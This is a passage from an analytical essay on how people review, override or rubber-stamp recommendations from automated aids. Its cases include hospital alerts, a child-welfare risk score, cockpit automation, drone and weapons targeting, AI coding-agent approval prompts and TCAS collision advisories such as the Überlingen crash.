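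Some of these overrides may have been reasonable. Staff overrode 99% of alerts about unverified home medications, but doctors often saw this alert before the pharmacists had finished their part of the check. Staff also overrode an alert about suicidal thoughts 98% of the time. A diagnosis such as depression anywhere on the patient's problem list could trigger it, even if the patient was in hospital for something else. But a nurse who dismisses this alert dozens of times for patients who are not at risk is poorly prepared to respond when it is correct.

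Staff don't have long to notice the difference. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites a hospital system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours of staff time, or just under five seconds per alert.

However, a high override rate does not prove alert fatigue. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found only three that reported whether overrides were appropriate. They point out that users with alert fatigue would be expected to override all kinds of alerts at similar rates, while users who still read the alerts would override some kinds more often than others.

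Some clinicians clearly respond differently to different alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports on 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Removing the drug was the default. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts overall, 4% in emergency care, and 52% in family and internal medicine. In the published counts, they overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before and 4% for everyone else. Family doctors probably see more patients who have taken these drugs for years without trouble, which could explain much of the difference between specialties. The low override rate in emergency care therefore doesn't establish that busy staff simply took the default.

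People can also click through an alert by accepting it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert that recommended blood pressure medication for patients with kidney disease and had the order already ticked. Doctors overrode more than half of the alerts, often for sensible reasons such as wanting to repeat the measurement. When they accepted the ticked order, they later signed it only about a third of the time. The researchers think the doctors changed their minds, but some may have accepted because it was the quickest way to close the window.

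In the control room, an operator who has stopped reading may habitually decline if accepting and declining both take one key press. If declining takes a supervisor's code, accepting is the quickest way to clear the screen, so the same operator opens breaker 7. The doctors still had to sign the order, which gave them another chance to notice a mistake, but on screen (d) the key press itself opens the breaker.

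### The hotline in Allegheny County

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decided whether reports of possible abuse or neglect warranted an investigation. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most cases, produced by a predictive model that the county had trained on past cases. If the model's score for the risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or more, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". Staff could still override the label and close the case without an investigation, but they needed a supervisor's approval.

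A technical fault then made some scores wrong, mainly because database queries returned zeros for families that did have a history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones staff saw.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it only because the model's score was miscalculated. They must therefore have investigated somewhat more than 66% of the correctly labelled cases. These figures come close to measuring how often staff followed the label when it was right and when it was wrong, except that "wrong" here means that the score was miscalculated, not that the family didn't need an investigation.

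So staff resisted the label fairly often, especially when it was wrong, even though every refusal needed a supervisor's approval. They still followed most of the wrong labels. Some of those cases would have led to an investigation anyway, since staff investigated about 45% of all cases and the wrongly labelled ones were probably riskier than average. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't report how often supervisors denied requests to refuse the label, so staff may have wanted to refuse more often than they did.

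The staff took notice of the scores. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label on a correct calculation, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards. This rise answers a possible objection, that staff who ignored the scores would also have handled the miscalculated cases differently from the correct ones. The score and the required approval arrived together, so the study cannot show how much of the rise each caused.

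Staff were better at catching scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of cases whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. The outcomes suggest they were right to investigate the underestimated cases more often, since more than half of those investigations led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigations.

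Staff may have caught scores that were too low because those errors were easier to see. A worker could open the county's records, find a long family history, and see that it didn't fit a low score. A score that was too high would have had no such obvious sign. Investigating a low-scoring case also required nobody's approval, but the evidence that this helped is weak. Closing a case in the lower ranges needed no approval either, and even there, staff were not noticeably good at spotting scores that were too high.

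De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the staff's access to those records, the time they had to inspect them, and their experience making these decisions before the tool existed. A queue of calls can put hotline workers under pressure, but the study imposed no countdown, and workers could consult a supervisor before deciding. The pilots in the icing simulator could not see the tailplane, and they had no time to ask for permission when their aircraft was near a stall. The hotline results show that trained people can resist a formal default when they are able to check it, but they are weak evidence about people who cannot check it.

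### Which refusals does friction stop?

Extra work deters people who don't feel strongly enough about refusing, and they are not always the ones who are mistaken. A required override that deterred refusals at random would prevent more errors than it caused only if more than half of the refusals were mistaken. If blocking a justified refusal did four times as much damage as allowing a mistaken one, more than 80% of refusals would have to be mistaken for the requirement to do more good than harm. For the Mayo Clinic's home medication alert, where most overrides were probably justified, requiring a typed reason would mostly waste time.

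People who have time to check can do better than chance, as the hotline staff did. Asking them for a reason may then make them look again and notice that a child's prescription has an adult dose. If someone has only ten seconds left, giving a reason takes up the time they would have used to check.

The consequences also depend on what happens while the override is pending. In Philadelphia, the patient went without the drug. On screen (d), breaker 7 stays closed while the operator phones the supervisor, which is fine as long as line 14 can carry the extra current. If the breaker opened automatically during the call, even an operator certain that the aid was wrong could be too late to prevent it.

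Strom told HCPLive that hospitals should use hard alerts "extremely judiciously", and gave the example of a doctor prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Hardly any doctor would have a good reason to insist on that prescription. The designers of the warfarin alert, by contrast, knew of one good reason to override it and let clinicians enter that reason on the screen, but clinicians with any other reason had to phone. A control room menu could have the same defect if it offered "maintenance on line 14" but not "the aid's outage records are out of date". An operator who noticed the stale records would then have to do the most work to decline, even though that is the refusal the control room most needs to hear about.

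## What happens when the system will act unless the operator stops it?

In the invented control room, an operator who checks every recommendation in time gets the same results from a veto design, such as screen (e) with its 20-second countdown, as from a consent design. The results diverge when something gets in the way:

| What happens at the desk | Consent design | Veto design |
|---|---|---|
| Operator checks and agrees | Operator presses approve, breaker opens | Breaker opens when the countdown ends |
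| Operator checks and objects | Breaker stays closed | Operator has to press cancel in time |
| Operator is busy with another alarm | Breaker stays closed | Breaker opens |
| Message never reaches the screen | Breaker stays closed | Breaker opens |
| Operator is still checking when time runs out | Breaker stays closed | Breaker opens |
| Operator's key press doesn't register | Breaker stays closed | Breaker opens |

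If the operator is busy, unsure or cut off, the system opens the breaker whether or not that is a good idea. A designer could pause the countdown until the operator acknowledges the message, but then an operator who has left the desk would block the action, much as in a design that requires the operator's consent.

Neither default is always safer. If line 14 is about to fail while the operator is on the phone, a system that waits for consent lets it fail. Suppose the aid is right nine times in ten, and operators are as likely to miss a good recommendation as a bad one. Then, for recommendations that nobody answers, consent is the better default only if a wrong action does more than nine times as much harm as a missed one. Line 14 can bear a small overload for a while, so a missed action does little harm there and consent probably suits it.

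Some systems act unless the operator stops them, but give no countdown. A semi-autonomous car, for example, keeps going until the driver steps in. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let such a car drive into an object on the road.

Operators also have to know what counts as a veto. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300-600 at Nagoya, Japan, which killed 264 people. The copilot had accidentally engaged a mode that makes the autopilot climb away from the ground, while both pilots kept trying to land. They pushed against the autopilot with the controls, but the aircraft's design at the time did not let them override it that way. Olson also cites a study of pilots in highly computerised cockpits, in which more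 than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it rather than taking over by hand.

### What pilots prefer and what they miss

Aviation researchers call this design management by exception. The alternative, in which the system waits for the operator's approval, is management by consent. In Olson and Sarter's survey *Automation Management Strategies*, 206 airline pilots strongly preferred consent, most often because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, when workload was high, and when the task was less critical. Letting automation handle minor tasks by itself makes sense, but the other two shifts are harder to justify, because a pilot too busy to approve an action is probably also too busy to notice that it is wrong.

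Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether requiring pilots' consent before automation acts gives them the control they want. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents using conventional cockpit automation, not AI, while responding to air traffic controllers' clearances to change route or altitude. Every descent contained a conflict that should have made the pilot refuse or intervene. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and let the automation go ahead.

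*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) defines the two kinds of conflict the researchers used. In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong, such as a clearance to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or does the task in an unexpected way. Pilots were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

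Olson gives an example of automation doing more than expected. Some flight computers delete the stored altitude restrictions when the pilot selects a different runway. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to meet those restrictions. Pilots mostly check that the changes they expect have happened, so a pilot who asked only for a new runway has no particular reason to look at the altitudes. Similarly, a control room operator could carefully verify that breaker 7 should open and approve the action without realising that the software will also close breaker 3.

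The pilots also did worse when a system loaded clearances into the flight computer for them. They were less likely to notice the impossible "descent". When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they intervened late or in the wrong way, for instance by troubleshooting an autopilot they presumed was faulty. Entering an altitude by hand takes longer, but it requires the pilot to read the number.

Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots detected fewer conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control, and also if they had low trust in the automation. Too much trust in the automation therefore doesn't explain these failures, and distrusting it apparently didn't help pilots look in the right places.

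### Four drones and a 30-second window

Since all of these pilots worked by consent, the experiment can't show whether they would have missed more with a veto. Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* describes two experiments by Ruff and colleagues that compared consent with a veto. People supervised up to four simulated drones. In the first experiment, they performed better and were more aware of the situation with consent than with a veto, but the second experiment found no difference.

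Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on missions to destroy air defences. They compared four versions of a rule-based aid. In the most automated version, the software armed and fired the weapons once preset conditions were met, such as the drone being at its target within the permitted time slot. Up to 30 seconds before each action, a box appeared that let the participant veto it. The participant was still responsible for judging whether firing was appropriate. In the other versions, participants armed and fired the weapons themselves.

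The researchers report evidence of automation bias among participants with the veto. The evidence is thin because each person completed only two half-hour sessions, leaving an average of six sessions per version. No version asked participants to approve a shot the computer had prepared, so the study compares a veto with doing the job by hand, not with consent.

Thirty seconds can be too short to notice a mistake, even with only one vehicle to watch. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, selected the wrong radio beacon while hurrying to prepare for an approach they hadn't planned. Olson reports that they took almost a minute to realise that the aircraft was heading nearly the opposite way. It later hit a mountain. With four drones, several veto boxes can be open at once, and the participant has to share the same 30 seconds among them.

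### Sixty per cent at most

Suppose an aid proposes an action every 15 seconds and a proper check takes 25 seconds. The operator can then properly check at most 60% of the proposals, or 144 of the 240 made each hour. Under a veto design, the other 96 go ahead without a proper check.

A longer veto window helps only up to a point:

| Veto window | Most that one operator can check over a long shift |
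|---|---|
| 20 seconds | None |
| 25 to 34 seconds | 50% |
| 35 seconds or more | 60% |

If the operator has 20 seconds to stop an action, the system acts before the operator can finish any check. With 25 seconds, the operator has to start checking as soon as a proposal arrives, and is still busy when the next one comes. From 35 seconds upwards, the operator always has something to check, and extra time only lets more proposals queue. A two-minute window can even be misleading, because an operator who works through the queue in order finishes the first ten checks in time, but every later check ends too late to stop the action unless the operator starts skipping proposals.

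*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper about reviewing AI output, gives the general rule. The number of items multiplied by the review time per item must not exceed the reviewers' available time:

V × L ≤ C

In the example, an operator receives 240 proposals an hour (V) and needs 25 seconds for each (L), which adds up to 6,000 seconds of work in a 3,600-second hour. The paper argues that if an organisation keeps breaking this rule, oversight exists in name only.

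The operator could give every proposal 15 seconds, but then none would get a proper check. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where a promotion can reduce the hours an examiner gets for each application. After such promotions, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

A consent button doesn't remove the problem. An operator who checks every proposal will have 96 left after the first hour, which is another 40 minutes of work. To keep up, the operator must approve some proposals unread. If an unread approval takes one second, the operator can check at most 140 proposals an hour and must approve the other 100 unread. That is slightly fewer checks than the 144 possible under a veto, because pressing the button takes time. The log would still list all 240 actions as approved by a human.

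Requiring the operator's consent still has one advantage over giving them a veto, because an operator who refuses to be rushed creates a backlog that a manager can see. With a veto, the system carries out the unchecked actions, so no backlog forms.

AI agents that write software work through a task in many steps and ask the user's permission for some of them. In interviews and a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the same "approval fatigue" and points out that these users have to supervise the agent while doing their own work. They became less careful even though no countdown forced them to decide quickly. Self-reports can't show how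 many harmful actions got through.

Some companies have responded by asking users for approval less often. Anthropic introduced an automatic mode in its coding agent, Claude Code, partly to reduce approval fatigue. Two rival tools, Copilot CLI and Codex, let users give a broader permission that lasts for a session or longer. This reduces the prompts to a number a person can review, but a user who approves a whole session consents only once and after that has something closer to a veto.

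*Let the Agent Do It?* also identifies a weakness in refusing actions one at a time. A user may want to rule out a whole approach, such as anything that requires a password, but can often only deny the step on the screen. Similarly, the control room operator could cancel the opening of breaker 7, only for the aid to propose opening breaker 8 based on the same stale outage records.

### Patriot and Aegis

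In 2003, the Patriot, a US air-defence missile system, shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. One of the aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado. Failures in the system's tracking and identification software, which was older automation rather than modern AI, contributed to both accidents. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error by an automated aid. The organisation's established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the cascade worse.

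A longer veto window might not have prevented these deaths. If the equipment that distinguishes friends from enemies has failed, extra seconds help only a crew with another source to check, such as someone on the radio who knows which aircraft are in the area. The habit of relying on automatic settings was a separate cause, and it was in place before either aircraft appeared. *What is Human in Judgment?* similarly argues that if procedures for present-day military AI require personnel to trust an aid more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who approved the procedures, not with a biased operator.

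The same paper also cites a disaster in which the crew trusted their equipment too little, the US warship Vincennes' shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and acted on their own wrong judgement. Requiring human approval before a weapon fires protects people only if the human is more likely than the machine to be right.

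### Random advice about whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had been. After they answered, a simulated AI robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

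| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The laboratory averages imply that participants switched to the robot's answer about 72% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and about 53% of the time when it was wrong and they were right. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but still gave up more than half of the correct answers that the robot disputed. (The online averages don't fit together as well. They imply that people abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones, whereas the researchers' own analysis found the opposite.)

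Participants had to choose to fire each missile, as in a consent design, and had no time limit. So neither a countdown nor silence mistaken for approval caused these errors. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, participants changed 67.9% of disputed answers when the robot was a talking humanoid and 65.1% when it was a machine that gave its verdicts in a text box.

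Participants had some excuse for deferring to the robot. They had seen each image only briefly, and those who changed their answers had initially been less confident (49 on a scale of 100, compared with 66 for those who didn't). The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but nobody told them after each round who had been right, so they had no good way to discover that it was guessing. The same deference would have looked sensible if the robot had usually been right. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not model real military targeting procedures.

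People may resist a machine's advice more when the question is moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often questioned whether a computer understood morality, and none of those advised by a robot said they had followed it blindly. People's stated reasons are weaker evidence than how often they change their answers. But a person with moral convictions has more grounds to question a machine's advice than someone trying to remember a symbol.

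### Does experience protect people?

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds, then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The estimated chance of changing it after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. The researchers conclude that automation bias is most common among people who know a little about AI.

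These percentages count every change, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the fall from 25% to 16% could mean better judgement or more stubbornness. But among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased, which is evidence for better judgement.

Many participants also had good reason to take advice. With no time limit, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 of five practice aircraft, when guessing would give 2.5. The effect of the deadline cannot be isolated, because in the harder rounds the researchers both shortened the time and hid more of the aircraft.

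*What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In rounds where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. These figures include cases where the person had already made the same mistake and so had nothing to switch. The cadets had done much better during practice, 77% correct against 52%, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The researchers suggest that military education and training in AI helped the cadets avoid the AI's mistakes. That is plausible, but the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when far more people had used AI.

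The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. This is sensible if the description is accurate, but an overconfident briefing could undo some of the benefit of training.

The paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice equally often, in about 45% of trials. But judging by the number of trials, the paper appears to count people who already agreed with the advice as rejecting it, so this figure is a poor measure of how often people turned down help they needed.

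### Targeting in Gaza and Iran

Israel's military has used two AI systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in Gaza. Early reports claimed that operators had only seconds to review each target that Lavender proposed. *What is Human in Judgment?* says this is probably incorrect, citing a 2024 Washington Post investigation. The paper attributes how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept before a strike.

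The two explanations are connected. If commanders lower the confidence threshold, the system proposes more targets, including more wrong ones, and the same reviewers have less time for each. Someone explaining a mistaken strike could therefore truthfully blame the threshold, the workload or the hurried review.

The United States uses the Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other data to identify targets. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took, and attacked thousands of targets in a short period. Getting information faster could give commanders more time to consider each target or more targets to consider, so the speed doesn't show how long they spent on each one.

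Before 2026, a US Army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The corps needed about 20 people, while the original cell had needed more than 2,000. If the number of targets was the same, each target received about a hundredth of the human attention. But many of the 2,000 were presumably gathering and combining information, so the number of people who weighed each decision may have fallen much less.

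A large number of strikes doesn't prove that anyone rushed. Twenty reviewers working eight-hour shifts could spend almost ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets. Whether that is enough depends on what they have to check. Ten minutes is more than enough to confirm that a building isn't on a list of protected sites, but if reviewers have to establish who is inside, and that takes an hour per building, the twenty of them could properly check only 160.

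## When is a direct order the better design?

Some decisions leave so little time that weighing a recommendation can be more dangerous than following it. The best-known example is the aircraft collision alert that pilots must obey even though it is called an "advisory".

### Climb or descend

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) follows fixed rules and is not AI, but pilots using it face real time pressure because another aircraft is approaching. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, radio devices that report information such as altitude. If an aircraft comes too close, the crew hears "traffic, traffic". This traffic advisory is a status message that prompts pilots to look for the other aircraft and get ready to act. If the danger remains, the crew hears a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", and an instrument shows how fast to climb or descend.

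Resolution advisories typically come 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a study by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, reports that pilots have five seconds to respond to the first advisory and 2.5 seconds for any that follow. A standard climb or descent is 1,500 feet per minute, and a level aircraft needs about three more seconds to reach that rate.

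If both aircraft have TCAS, the two devices coordinate, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Suppose two aircraft are level at the same height, 36 seconds from collision. The standard response times give these results:

| What the crews do | Vertical gap after 36 seconds |
|---|---|
| Both obey within five seconds | About 1,470 feet |
| One obeys, the other responds 15 seconds late | About 1,100 feet |
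| One obeys, the other stays level | About 740 feet |
| One obeys, the other moves the same way at the same rate | None |

A crew loses 25 feet of separation for every second it hesitates. If it thinks the order over and goes the opposite way, it can lose all of the separation. That choice may look sensible from the crew's own cockpit, but the right direction depends on what the other crew is doing.

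### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, published the official account in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

Both aircraft were at about 36,000 feet. A single air traffic controller in Zurich was handling them and covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the controller's visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict but couldn't get through by phone.

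| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller tells the crew to descend | |
| 36 | Crew starts to descend and hears "climb, climb" | "Descend, descend" |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | Aircraft is descending |
| 22 | | "Increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't notice |
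| 8 | "Increase climb" | |

The Boeing's captain obeyed almost at once. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no duties on that flight pointed out the instruction to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls briefly pulled back, and the descent stopped getting steeper. Then the controller repeated the instruction to descend, and the pilot pushed forward again.

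The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller's order instead of the one from TCAS. The controller's came seven seconds earlier, and hurried people tend to keep whichever answer came first. Their operations manual also gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The BFU listed the crew's manoeuvre and the controller's late instruction as immediate causes, but it also blamed incomplete and contradictory rules about TCAS.

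Either order would probably have worked on its own. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, so if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The accident is therefore evidence that everyone has to know in advance which order takes priority when two can conflict. It is much weaker evidence that pilots should never question a machine.

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to obey resolution advisories whatever air traffic control tells them. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory. International rules now require pilots to respond immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation office BAZL, confirms that this applies even when the advisory contradicts air traffic control.

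Engineers also changed TCAS. The version on both aircraft could not reverse its orders if two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically, as these two did near the end. The next version can reverse its order to a crew that is obeying if the other crew is not. It also replaced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because many pilots had misunderstood the old order and climbed or descended faster instead of slower.

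### How often pilots obey

Pilots often fail to follow resolution advisories correctly, even with clearer rules. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used 12 months of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to examine 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. By a strict measure, pilots were flying 38% of them correctly after eight seconds, and 55% of those that lasted at least 12 seconds correctly after 12 seconds. By a second measure, which counts pilots as complying if they are changing their rate of climb or descent as fast as the standard expects, compliance was 55% after eight seconds and 54% after 12.

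The strict measure also classed 34% of responses as going the wrong way after eight seconds, compared with 1% by the second measure. Most of these were responses to "level off". If an aircraft is climbing fast when the order comes, the strict measure counts it as going the wrong way until it stops climbing, even if the pilot is already slowing the climb.

For orders to climb or descend, the published counts can be combined. By the second measure, after eight seconds pilots were following 31% of these 270 orders properly and another 39% too weakly. In 23% of cases the radar showed no clear response, and in 3% the aircraft moved the wrong way. (The rest were excessive responses.)

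The radar study did not look into pilots' reasons, but EUROCONTROL had earlier surveyed 3,800 pilots from 90 countries. The 131 reasons they gave for not following an advisory included:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Saw or was avoiding the other aircraft | 45% |
| Advisory ended before the pilot could respond | 15% |
| Too close to the ground | 11% |
| Did not trust TCAS | 5% |
| Conflicting instruction from air traffic control | 4% |

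EUROCONTROL considers about 38% of the reasons potentially legitimate, but not the most common one. In a few seconds, a pilot is unlikely to be able to tell whether the aircraft they can see is the one that triggered the advisory, or where it is heading. At Überlingen, the controller told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left, and their navigator thought it would pass beneath them.

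The survey-based estimate is that pilots don't follow about 11% of advisories, far below the radar figures. Pilots who respond late or too gently may believe that they obeyed, and those who volunteer for a survey may be more conscientious than average. Neither study separated right advisories from wrong ones, so neither shows how often pilots follow each kind.

Conflicts with air traffic control are rare but still happen. *TCAS RA Survey* describes a 2011 incident over Switzerland in which a business jet's crew heard "climb" but followed a controller's clearance to descend. Their jet passed an airliner with a separation of 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. Both pilots were managers at their airline, and following the controller was against its procedures.

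### How reliable does an aid have to be?

If an order makes operators follow correct recommendations more often, it will probably make them follow wrong ones more often too. Whether an order is the better design depends on how often the AI is right.

Suppose there are only two options, so that an operator who declines a wrong recommendation always takes the right action. Let *r* be the aid's reliability, meaning the share of its recommendations that are right. Operators decide correctly when they follow a right recommendation or decline a wrong one:

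correct decisions = *r* × following rate when right + (1 − *r*) × (1 − following rate when wrong)

Now replace an advisory display with an order. Call the increase in the following rate when right *G*, and the increase in the following rate when wrong *L*. The order adds *r* × *G* correct decisions and (1 − *r*) × *L* mistakes, so it is better when:

*r* × *G* > (1 − *r*) × *L*, or equivalently *r* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

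The following rates in this example are invented:

| | Advisory display | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Following rate when right | 85% | 95% |
| Following rate when wrong | 40% | 70% |
| Correct decisions if the aid is right 70% of the time | 77.5% | 75.5% |
| Correct decisions if the aid is right 75% of the time | 78.75% | 78.75% |
| Correct decisions if the aid is right 90% of the time | 82.5% | 88.5% |

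Here *G* is 10 percentage points and *L* is 30, so the order is better if the aid is right more than 30/40, or 75%, of the time. If following a wrong recommendation is five times as harmful as declining a right one, *L* is multiplied by five and the threshold rises to 150/160, or about 94%.

The threshold can also be very low. Nearly two-thirds of the advisories that Michalski and Drozdowski examined were orders to level off, which typically come when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned height and another is at the next level. Many of these aircraft would presumably have levelled off anyway, so obeying an unnecessary order does little harm. If following a wrong recommendation did only a tenth as much harm as declining a right one, the threshold in the example would be 23%. But following a wrong order to climb into another aircraft's path does far more harm,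 so a single ratio can't describe both kinds of error.

Time pressure can also lower the threshold. Operators who have no time to check, and no other evidence, can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones, so an order should increase how often they follow each kind by about the same amount. If *G* equals *L*, the threshold is 50% when following a wrong recommendation is as bad as not following a right one, and 83% when it is five times as bad.

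The formula ignores the time an order may save and the need for people to coordinate, both of which favour orders. It also ignores how false alarms affect later obedience. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) criticises TCAS for assuming that every pilot waits five seconds and then carries out the manoeuvre precisely, and warns that frequent false alarms can lead pilots to behave in ways that make the whole system less safe. Refusals are less valuable when there are more than two options, because an operator who declines a wrong recommendation may still choose a wrong action. Designers would have to measure *G* and *L* with their own operators, under a realistic deadline, rather than take them from an invented example.

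### When a reliable aid becomes unreliable

The *r* in the formula must be the aid's reliability in the situation where it gives the order, which can be much lower than its average reliability. One example is Air France 447, an airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The official investigation found that the flight director's bars, which form the cross that pilots steer by, reappeared while the airspeed data were unreliable.

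A flight director gives good commands on ordinary flights, so pilots learn to follow it. That record is poor evidence that a command shown during a sensor failure is correct. If the command bars disappear and then return, the crew may also think the fault has cleared. A command display that has disappeared should not return until the data behind it are sound, whether or not pilots follow its commands.

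An aid's average reliability can hide conditions in which it is usually wrong. Suppose an aid is right 99.9% of the time in normal conditions but only 30% of the time when a sensor fails, which affects one recommendation in 2,000. Its overall reliability is still 99.87%. A designer using a 94% threshold would approve presenting its recommendations as orders, and operators would then have to follow recommendations that are usually wrong when the sensor fails. In the icing simulator, wrong commands did more harm than wrong status reports.

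One remedy is to withdraw the order when the aid may be unreliable or obeying may be unsafe. TCAS gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground, and no orders to descend below about 1,100 feet. Pilots must also give stall, wind shear and terrain warnings priority over TCAS. In the invented control room, the aid could stop recommending breaker operations once its outage records were more than an hour old, and show only the load on line 14.

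This works only for failures that designers anticipate and the aid can detect. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026), US aviation guidance acknowledges that collision avoidance systems can give false advisories and that an aircraft may briefly track itself as a threat.

### Could an AI system give the orders?

An order is most likely to be the better design when the aid has proved reliable in that kind of situation, there are few possible actions, people have to coordinate, and nobody has time to check the recommendation. TCAS fits these conditions fairly well, although coordination matters less often than the Überlingen collision might suggest. Only 172 of the 1,084 encounters in the radar study involved advisories in both aircraft. But a crew may not know whether the other aircraft has received an advisory, so they need the same rule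 every time.

An aid with few possible actions is easier to test, and its orders are easier to practise. But the pilots in EUROCONTROL's survey reported that their training often left out the less common advisories. Only about 30% had practised those that require crossing the other aircraft's altitude.

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, probably comes closer than any other automated decision system to meeting all four conditions. Its engineers replaced TCAS's hand-written rules with a policy computed by optimisation, which weighs possible actions against the probabilities of what might happen next. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that ACAS X performs better partly because it accounts for uncertainty in the tracking data. The pilot still receives the same kinds of orders as before, so engineers can search a limited set of encounters for failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing*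 searched for likely failures in a development version using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

Most of the AI recommenders in earlier sections meet these conditions less well. The Copenhagen cardiac arrest alert nearly meets those on time and number of actions, but a dispatcher can often check it by asking whether the patient is breathing. The family doctors' assistant had to choose among many diagnoses, and the doctors had time to question the patient further. Allegheny County's hotline staff caught some of the model's errors, so making them obey it would have wasted their judgement.

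AI agents that write software can take so many different actions that a high average success rate may be a poor guide to whether the action on the screen is correct. Better models will raise *r*, perhaps well above the threshold for many routine tasks, but developers will still need evidence for the unusual cases. In weapons systems, following a wrong recommendation can kill people on the operator's own side, as in the Patriot accidents, so the threshold may be extremely high even when there is little time.

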